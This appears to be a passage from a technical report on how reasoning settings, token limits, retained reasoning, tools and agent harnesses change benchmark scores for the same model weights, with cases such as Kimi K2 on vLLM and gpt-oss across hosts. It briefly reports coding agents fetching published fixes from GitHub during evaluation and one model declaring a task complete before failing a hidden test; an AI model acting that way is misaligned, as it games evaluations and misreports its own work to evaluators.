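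Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with thinking off still wrote explanations and inferences into many multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Some of the ability measured in this mode may depend on that visible working.

### When the model runs out of room

Reasoning uses tokens, so an output limit that suits a plain chat model can greatly lower a reasoning model's score. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) isolated this effect by testing Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the model had the same output limit and always chose the most probable token. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with reasoning on.

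In reasoning mode, 98.6% of responses hit the token limit, and the few that finished were all correct. The grader tried to extract a number from the unfinished responses, which if anything favoured reasoning mode. The gap between the two modes closed at 2,048 tokens. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did no better under a tight limit, scoring 95.5% with reasoning off and 18.4% with it on at 512 tokens.

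These problems needed little reasoning, so the experiment mostly measured the harm done by cutting the model off. On harder tasks, a token limit can hide a benefit that appears only when the model can reason at length. In *Sanzaru*, reasoning with a 4,096-token cap raised Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate from 20.4% to 30.6%, while reasoning without a cap raised it to 59.7%. On the harder part of the benchmark, the rate rose from 8.3% with reasoning off to 50.0% without a cap. Someone who tried only the capped setting might conclude that reasoning helps only a little.

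Removing the limit can cause the opposite problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ended their reasoning on some prompts, and that runs without a cap produced scores near zero. The evaluators made the models stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens, a limit they called arbitrary because Qwen had published no official one. Cutting off only the reasoning, unlike cutting off the whole response, still lets the model answer. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a way to do this. When the reasoning reaches a set length, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that time is short and closes the reasoning block, and the model answers from what it has written so far. If the original serving program did this and its replacement does not, the same weights can fail to give an answer.

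The developers' comparisons change temperature together with the reasoning mode, so they don't show what happens when a model reasons at the wrong temperature. Temperature could still matter, since sampling errors affected some hosted versions of Moonshot's Kimi models. But the measured effects of reasoning mode and output length are large enough to deserve attention first.

### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

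In a long task, the harness also decides whether the model sees its own earlier reasoning. Suppose a model reasons ($r_t$), makes a tool call ($a_t$) and receives a result ($o_t$). *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) writes the two possible histories for the next step roughly as

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + r_t + a_t + o_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + o_t,$$

where the plus sign means adding text to the end. In the second history, the model sees what it did and what came back, but has to work out again why it did it.

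MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built its M2 model to work with the first kind of history. Soon after the release, MiniMax (2025) noticed that many users' software was deleting the reasoning. A widely used interface for chat models had no way to send it back, and many programs that used another interface simply left it out. MiniMax published scores for both versions:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
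|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

These are a developer's own figures, published without error margins in a post that also recommends its paid service. MiniMax did have a practical reason to investigate, since in *Aligning to What?* it attributes much of the community's feedback about performance gaps to accidentally discarded reasoning. The later technical report lists software engineering among the tasks that gained most, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.2-point gain in the table. That gain may be small because the files a programming agent has edited preserve most of its progress.

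Other work finds smaller benefits. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Qwen3 models did about 2 to 5% better on a test of tool calls over several turns when the reasoning was kept. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks for a model trained to reason between tool calls.

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), however, found that keeping the reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result on three of four tasks involving conversations with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. It improved only bargaining, where the margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

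Reasoning afresh at each step seems to matter more than being able to see old reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to track a changing state. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, and the rate stayed low even when the software removed each turn's reasoning before the next. When the model could not reason afresh, seeing its old reasoning partly made up for this, and the estimated benefit grew in longer episodes.

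No single way of handling the conversation history is correct for every model. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to drop the reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it between tool calls. MiniMax asks developers to keep the full history. The right choice depends at least partly on training, as the title of *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) also suggests, so a rule borrowed from one model may be wrong for another.

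### Why role descriptions matter less

A lost system prompt may also have contained a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician". Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on four model families using 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy. The models are old and factual questions are a narrow test, so the result doesn't rule out effects on tone, willingness to answer or longer tasks.

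"You are an expert mathematician" and "Reasoning: high" are both short and seem to ask for better answers. Their effects differ, probably because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason for longer after the second, while a general role description usually isn't tied to a particular way of working. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, none of which varied both kinds of wording in the same model. Some role descriptions may be exceptions. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers never to change the sentence that identifies gpt-oss as ChatGPT, and a description that appeared throughout training could matter more than one a customer made up. The findings also don't cover task rules or tool definitions, which give the model information it can't guess.

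### What to vary first

An investigator who doesn't know the original system prompt should start with the reasoning setting and the output limit. There are usually only a few settings to try, and scores can differ by more than 50 points between them. The investigator should vary the two together, because testing high effort under a short limit could make the best setting look like the worst. If no one knows the exact phrase that switches the reasoning setting, the investigator can try candidates and compare the length of the reasoning. A phrase that works should change the length noticeably within a few dozen hard questions, before anyone grades the answers.

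For tasks with several turns, the next experiment compares a history that includes the earlier reasoning with one that omits it. Sampling settings come after that, starting with any values the developer published for the chosen mode. Rewriting the role description can wait, because there are many possible wordings and the expected gain is small.

The highest-scoring setting is the right one for estimating reachable performance, but the original service may have used a lower one to save money. A service can also run at the wrong setting by mistake, as Microsoft's Azure once did with gpt-oss's effort level. Logs of reasoning token counts can help identify the setting that was used. If high effort produces five times as many tokens as the logs show on similar tasks, the deployed model was probably running at a lower level.

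## Experiments that add, remove or replace tools and agent scaffolds

Tools and scaffolds change what a model can do while it works on a task. Losing them can lower its score by more than 50 points or hardly at all, depending in large part on what the investigator replaces them with. Swapping one complete, working coding harness for another usually changes the score by a few points, but a substitute that lacks memory, a needed tool or a proper connection to the task can cause a much larger error.

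### Why the same weights can score differently

Some tasks require actions that a model can't take without tools. For example, it can't repair a program in a folder it can't open, however much it knows about programming. Other tasks are possible in plain text but slow and error-prone. To trace a path through a large maze, a model without tools has to write out every step and may get any of them wrong. With a code interpreter, it can write and run a short search program instead.

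Tools also return results, so a model can fix its code after a failed test. A scaffold can keep files, notes or summaries after a task outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the harness into six jobs: controlling what the model observes, what stays in its context, how the loop of calls runs, which actions are available, where work is stored and how results are checked. A substitute harness that does five of these well can still greatly lower the model's score if it does the sixth badly.

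*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a formal argument for moving computation outside the model. A strategy is feasible for a model $M$ under a token budget $B$ if the model gives a probability above zero to at least one way of carrying it out in $B$ tokens or fewer. Let $\operatorname{supp}_B(M)$ be the set of feasible strategies. The theorem states that for any budget and any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, once the problem is large enough,

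$$\operatorname{supp}_B(M_{\text{text}}) \subsetneq \operatorname{supp}_B(M_{\text{tool}}).$$

The model with a tool can do everything the text-only model can, because it can always leave the tool unused. It can also do some tasks that the text-only model can't. If a task requires simulating a million steps, for example, the model with a tool could write and run a program of perhaps 60 tokens. The text-only model would have to write out the steps, which would not fit in a budget of 30,000 tokens.

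The theorem treats a strategy as feasible even if the model would choose it only once in a billion attempts, so it doesn't predict how much any real score will rise. Real tools also take up context and can confuse a model that learned to use different ones.

### With tools and without

Comparisons of the same weights with and without tools are scarce, partly because many agent tasks make no sense without tools. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a harness that makes a model read a source before it answers, designed for research groups that run their own models. The harness raised the scores of three models by 0.53, 0.49 and 0.16 over the same models without it. The model with the smallest gain declined to answer 34% of the questions inside the harness, compared with 7% or 8% for the other two, so its small gain may reflect caution or shallow searching more than a lack of ability.

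The difference is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%. The test's operator, the nonprofit ARC Prize, does not enable code execution or other extra tools by default. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the harness maker Strands Agents, describes giving the same model a shell, search and file operations. Strands Agents' program also saved each board to a file and logged every move. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games and scored 99.95%.

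That is a gap of almost 70 points, but the effect of the tools is known less precisely than that figure suggests. The log added memory as well as tools, and the harness maker reported the result itself. Strands Agents also used 25 games, whereas the official score comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. If the 25 were the public games, difficulty wouldn't explain the gap, because ARC Prize describes the public games as harder. But anyone can study public games while designing a harness, so some of the gain may not carry over to new games.

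A tool can also give the model the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first let coding agents use the web while repairing software. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. An investigator who reconnects a recovered model to the internet could make the same mistake.

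### One set of weights, several scaffolds

METR's 2024 study, in which elaborate scaffolding raised the share of tasks GPT-4 solved from 30% to 38%, also measured how much OpenAI's later training had contributed. With the same basic scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompting might have narrowed that gap. Still, the training seems to have mattered more than the scaffold for GPT-4, and recovered weights retain the effects of training. METR also found that one public scaffold performed very poorly until the team made two small additions, code to shorten long outputs and code to stop commands that ran for too long.

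A year later, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported a larger gap. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. It scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use that model scored 62.2%. This was not a controlled comparison. High-scoring scaffolds often spend more computing on each task and include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. The top entry on a leaderboard is also the best of many attempts by many teams. (OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability in February 2026, after finding flawed tests and signs that models had seen problems in training. Its scores are useful here only for comparing harnesses on the same weights.)

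*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of spatial biology data, found a similar range for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 38.4% in a slightly modified minimal coding harness, 48.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% in the Latch agent harness.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison. Starace registered his predictions in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts per question. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between deciding and acting in a single loop. The second scaffold splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it uses any tool.

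On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores leave out attempts that ended in an error because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those attempts as wrong halves the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault arose when the model fetched web pages, so leaving out the failed attempts may have removed some of the harder questions, and 28 points is probably an upper estimate.

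ReAct also differed in its tools, with a web browser in place of the other two scaffolds' search tool and text editor. Opus did about equally well in those two scaffolds, which shared one set of tools, so much of the apparent effect of the scaffold on Opus could come from the tools. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the order of the work mattered even with the same tools. When it wrote the whole plan first, its accuracy on the easier questions fell to 22.6%, clearly lower than in both other scaffolds.

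### When a swap changes little

None of these comparisons shows how much a score would have changed if the researchers had run the same harness again. Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses and measured this variation by repeating at least one run for every model. They kept the harness makers' settings except where the test required a change. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, offers a single command-line tool and never trims the conversation. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add separate tools for files and searches, long system prompts and automatic summaries of old messages.

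No harness consistently scored highest. The larger of two task sets had 445 scored tasks. Across the four models tested on it, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points, even after accounting for statistical uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% with the three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness.

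There were exceptions, and their direction varied by model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points. This deficit coincided with cutoffs at the output limit, after which OpenCode does not continue the response. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

*PLE* (2026), a set of 85 physical-engineering tasks, shows the same pattern over a wider range of models. Ten models ran in all seven harnesses, three times each. For eight of the ten, the lowest and highest scores were at most 4 points apart. The table lists six of the ten models, including the two with larger gaps.

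| Model | Lowest harness | Second-lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.1% | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 26.0% | 28.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% |

For both exceptions, a single harness accounts for most of the range. Without it, Gemini 4 Argon's scores span about 5 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's about 2. Other models did well in those two harnesses, so the low scores seem to come from the particular pairing of model and harness. An investigator who tries only one harness has a small chance of picking the bad one, and couldn't tell if that had happened. Trying three or four would probably expose the problem.

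An average can also hide effects that cancel out. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one on 80 tasks and found an overall difference of 1.25 points. The model did better in the neutral harness on 61 tasks in existing code repositories (46.7% to 37.7%), but better in Anthropic's on 19 contest problems (84.2% to 60.5%). Nineteen problems are too few to estimate the size of that lead precisely, but the evidence that the harness's effect differs between the two kinds of task is reasonably strong.

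Small tests make these effects harder to detect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning an unchanged setup moved it by 2. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

These results suggest that losing a scaffold is often less serious than losing a reasoning setting, if the investigator has a complete harness of the same general kind. Liu and Han cite two findings from other researchers that limit this conclusion. Zheng and colleagues found that one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. Thangarajah and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less.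 A company's agent model, trained in the company's own harness, could easily have the same weakness.

### Which parts make the difference

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time. They tested two models on 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a working program without its source code and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

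| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent alone | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| with tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| with helper agents built for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| with compression of the conversation history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| with all the components tested | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

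The file tools allowed nothing that a command line couldn't already do. They still helped, which suggests that the form of a tool matters as well as its function. The components together recovered most of the lead of the two commercial-grade harnesses, so an investigator may not need to reproduce a large product in full. (Both models ran with reasoning off, and the gains might be different with it on.)

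Transcripts suggest how the components helped. In one task, the model with the basic harness ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its result passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the model with the basic harness ran the program only three times before writing its own, which passed 62%. With the fuller harness, it ran the program 45 times and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues conclude that good components keep the model from exploring too much or too little, though two selected cases can only illustrate that.

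Compression lowered the scores, probably because these tasks depend on details from early in the work. It cut the number of input tokens by 54% for one model and 77% for the other, and the agents also took far fewer steps. This doesn't mean compression is harmful in general, because Mini-SWE-agent normally keeps the whole history, so compression could only remove information the model would otherwise have had. When the history doesn't fit in the context window, the old messages would be lost without a summary. Liu and Han cite a test in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window.

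Checking work before finishing may also help. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested harnesses that AI agents had built. In one case, a model working in the harness built by Claude Opus 5.5 ran the existing tests before it stopped. In ordinary Claude Code, the same model declared the task complete and failed the hidden test. The comparison used only five tasks.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, attribute many failures to what they call the intent-execution gap. For example, a model may intend to change one occurrence of a line, but the editing tool changes every match. A harness may also shorten a long output and cut the line reporting a failed test, so the model continues on a false premise. They built a simple harness to avoid such errors. It returns each command's exit code and error text, keeps the beginning and end of long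 outputs, rejects ambiguous edits and shows what each successful edit changed.

They then ran models from seven families through it, five times per benchmark, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Of the 66 published scores, 44 fell within the uncertainty of the new measurement, 17 were below it and only five were above it. Four of those five came from SWE-bench Pro, where public test environments contain later versions of the code. That leak can raise a score by up to 6.9%, which might partly explain why the published scores were higher.

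This is the best evidence that an outsider can recover a model's performance without its developer's scaffold, but it is less encouraging for someone who has only a file of weights. The models were intact and properly served, so the experiment replaced the scaffold but left the templates and parsers in place. Gupta and colleagues also had published scores to compare against, and without them they could not have told whether the harness was good enough.

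Even this general-purpose harness needed adjustments for each family. GPT models did best with a particular patch format for editing files. Grok 4.20 performed poorly with one combined tool for viewing and editing, and better with separate tools. Line numbers helped most models read files, but Grok confused them with the text. Telling Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls encouraged them to test their ideas, while the same instruction led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls until they reached the number. Someone who doesn't know a recovered model's family would have to find what works for it by trial and error.

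### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A harness can change a score by more than 35 points without supplying extra tools. The clearest example is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results from September 2026 in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and to shorten long conversations by "compaction", which replaces older material with a summary.

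| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results in the two columns were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher score cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize's policy is to report single runs, so small differences within a column mean little. Chance might also have contributed to the odd drop between no effort and low effort in the Standard harness. The gap between the columns is far too large and consistent for chance to explain.

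The reasoning setting, which had a large effect in other tests, hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness but moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at each move, and more reasoning effort partly makes up for the loss. An investigator who finds a recovered model unusually sensitive to its reasoning setting might therefore check whether the harness is discarding earlier reasoning.

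OpenAI had described this mechanism two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which deleted its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the effect of each change is unknown, and it had an obvious interest in a higher score. But its explanation agrees with MiniMax's results for dropped reasoning, and ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger difference.

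People disagree about which score describes the model. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, because these best match real use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has argued that a truly general system shouldn't need task-specific human guidance. That is a good objection to a harness full of strategies for puzzle games, but it applies much less to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI offers for any long task.

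People confused the argument by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's result came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site had published the mismatched comparison. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

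If Astra's weights were recovered without their harness, the Standard score of 62.7% would underestimate both how well the model used to perform and how well it could perform again. OpenAI's products retain reasoning and use compaction. The person running the weights can save the reasoning text directly, and writing a program to summarise old messages is ordinary engineering work. The Standard score would still be the right one for comparing Astra with another recovered model in the same minimal harness.

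### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

Many people expect better models to plan, check their work and manage their notes unaided, so that the harness matters less each year. Results from software repair give this some support. Hu and colleagues compared two harnesses, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, using leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands was ahead by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of this decline occurs because a model that already scores well has less room to improve. But OpenHands had 29% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with the older model and only 16% fewer with the newer one, so the smaller room for improvement doesn't explain the whole decline.

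Their own tests on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro gave less consistent results. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the oldest very little and those in the middle more. It made almost no difference to the newest, which scored 34.3% and 33.7% with the two scaffolds.

On longer and more open-ended work, the trend reversed. On ProgramBench, weaker models gained no more from OpenCode than stronger ones did, and only the newest models benefited consistently. Hu and colleagues found a similar turning point on GitTaskBench, in which agents use existing code repositories to complete varied tasks. They suggest that developers have trained recent models heavily on repair problems, which would let those models manage with a simple harness on repair tasks but not on other work.

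Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, with failed connections left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest. Models from other companies didn't fit a simple pattern either. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 17.

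ARC-AGI-3 is an even clearer exception, because Astra's score in the Standard harness was more than a third below its best, even though it was OpenAI's strongest released model at the time. A small gap between harnesses may also mean that a model does poorly in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on *PLE* varied by less than a point across seven harnesses, but none was above 14.2%.

The evidence fits a narrower claim that as models improve, they need less help with tasks that a plain command line and a short history already make possible. When a task depends on something the harness lacks, a stronger model may lose more because it would have made better use of what is missing. An investigator can't rely on a recovered model's strength to make up for a poor harness, especially on long tasks.

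### Whether the order of models survives

Rankings seem to be more robust than scores when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined eight benchmarks and, by Starace's count, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to predict results on a full benchmark from fewer tasks, including results with a scaffold that didn't exist when the tasks were chosen. Predictions of absolute scores became worse with a new scaffold, while predictions of rank order held up.

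This can happen whenever a scaffold changes scores without changing the models' order. Suppose three models score 30%, 40% and 50% in one scaffold and 48%, 55% and 62% in another. Predictions based on the first set of scores would be 12 to 18 points too low but would rank the models correctly. Among the ten models that ran in every *PLE* harness, Claude Opus 5.5 always came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second, while Gemini 4 Argon ranged from third to fifth.

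Ndzomga suggests that the stability may arise because only a minority of scaffolds are designed together with one particular model, so their unusual effects disappear in the average. This should worry an investigator, because a deployed agent's original harness may well belong to that minority. If it does, the model could have ranked much higher in that harness than it does in a generic one.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that how closely scaffolds agree on the ranking of models varies by benchmark. Its measure of agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. Changing the scaffold could change which tasks a model solved without changing its total much. The ranking of harnesses can likewise change with the model. In *Singularity-Bench*, MiniMax M3's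 mean score was 0.34 with the harness built by Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.11 with Claude Code, but both of the other models tested scored lower with the Opus-built harness than with Claude Code.

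## Cases where the right weights were run with the wrong harness

Engineers who host open models have repeatedly run a developer's own weights and got worse results than the developer did. These were accidents, unlike the controlled template experiments, and the engineers had the documentation and often the developer's help. Anyone testing a recovered model would probably have less guidance.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

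Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells access to them through its own service. It released a test of 4,000 requests so people could check other companies' versions of Kimi K2. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running this test on vLLM with the weights and chat template from Moonshot's official download page.

The model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's service, all of them valid, but only 218 tool calls succeeded on vLLM. The faulty vLLM setup still returned output for 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, but about 1,000 more replies ended without a tool call than on Moonshot's service.

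Most of Kimi's loss under vLLM came from a missing generation prompt. When the engineer applied the template outside vLLM and sent the finished string straight to the model, most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the template therefore worked, and the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template. For security reasons, vLLM passes a model's formatting function only the settings that the function names. Kimi's function accepted the generation-prompt setting through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Without the generation prompt, the input stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting its own turn. Moonshot fixed this by naming the setting in the function.

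Empty messages caused another problem. A model that calls a tool often writes nothing to the user in the same turn, so the conversation history contains an assistant message with no text. vLLM converted this empty text into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template handled only plain text, so it printed the list, brackets and quotation marks included, into the prompt as part of the model's earlier turn, just before the tool call. Moonshot changed the template to accept either form.

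The last fault was in the parser. Kimi labels each tool call with the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2". Sometimes the model wrote only "search:2", and vLLM's parser, which split the label at the full stop, failed and threw away an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's team explained that the model can pick up unfamiliar labels from a conversation history that came from another system. Moonshot's own service renames all the old labels before the model sees them, a step that is in neither the weights nor the template.

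| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before repair | vLLM after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

For the repaired setup, the post's table lists 1,007 successful calls and 318 errors, but its text gives 971 and 316. The different error counts suggest two separate runs, though the engineer doesn't explain the difference. By either count, successful calls rose more than fourfold, to between 75% and 78% of the number on Moonshot's service.

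The repaired model attempted slightly more calls than the official one, but not always on the same requests. Its precision, the share of its calls that came at the right time, was 82.0%. Its recall, the share of the expected calls that it made, was 85.2%. The test combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 83.6\%.$$

Two runs of the same model can disagree because of random sampling, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope includes a later version of the test, for the Kimi K2 Thinking model, and gives about 73% agreement with the official service as a rough pass mark.

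### What the Enforcer was hiding

The invalid calls were harder to explain, because Moonshot's service had none. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer. For example, it might call an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history. vLLM's post describes this as a known failing of the model. Moonshot's service hides it with a private component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked.

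The Enforcer uses *constrained decoding*, which limits the tokens the model can produce. In its usual form, the serving software works out the set $A$ of tokens allowed at each step and replaces the model's probabilities $P$ with

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(x)}{\sum_{a \in A} P(a)} & \text{if } x \in A, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the request offers only a search tool, the model can't complete the name of an image generator, however strongly the weights favour it.

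Someone who didn't know about the Enforcer could have spent weeks looking for another formatting fault. The weights and the Enforcer together produced the official score of zero errors. Reproducing the model's past performance would require a similar component, which someone with only the weights could add because constrained decoding is a well-known technique.

The number of usable tool calls fell from 1,286 to 218, but that doesn't measure how many tasks the model could complete. An agent that lost five calls in six might fail nearly every long task, or it might do almost as well without those calls if the questions were easy.

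### One model on eleven hosts

The same open weights can also perform differently across hosting companies. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 11 hosts. It ran the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times on each, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported the median scores and the updated results five days later.

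| Host | 15 August | 20 August | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita and Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% | |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | none given |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | repaired, cause not given |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | none given |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | ignored the reasoning setting, then repaired |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | none given |
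| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed | compressed the weights |

Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. A Microsoft employee confirmed the fault and said his team had fixed it. Azure's score of 80.0% matches the one OpenAI had published for medium effort, so anyone who compared the two would have had a strong clue to the cause without access to Azure's servers.

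CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, so its 36.7% is a different case. The company promised in a press release that these versions kept the original accuracy, but compression changes the weights, and restoring the right template or reasoning setting would not undo that. Willison suggests that compression helps explain the low score. A harness fault could also have contributed, but nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

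The difference between Azure and the best hosts is four problems on a 30-problem exam. Most users would not notice, since the model still reasoned and answered fluently. Willison thinks tool calls are especially vulnerable, because a host that gets the model's trained conventions slightly wrong can cause unpredictable errors that are hard to trace.

OpenAI has since published its own checks in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*. It says hosts have to convert requests into the harmony format, return the model's reasoning between tool calls and support an unusual number format for the weights. A quick test sends a series of requests that need tools. A host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on two measures, normally defined as success in at least one of $k$ attempts and success in all $k$. OpenAI calls this a smoke test, meaning it checks for major faults but doesn't guarantee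 accuracy. Hosts can then run AIME, GPQA and the medical test HealthBench, and compare the results with OpenAI's published scores.

### Moonshot's tests for other hosts

Moonshot AI's early test covered only tool calls. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. A broader set of tests followed in 2026 with Kimi K2.6, as Moonshot describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

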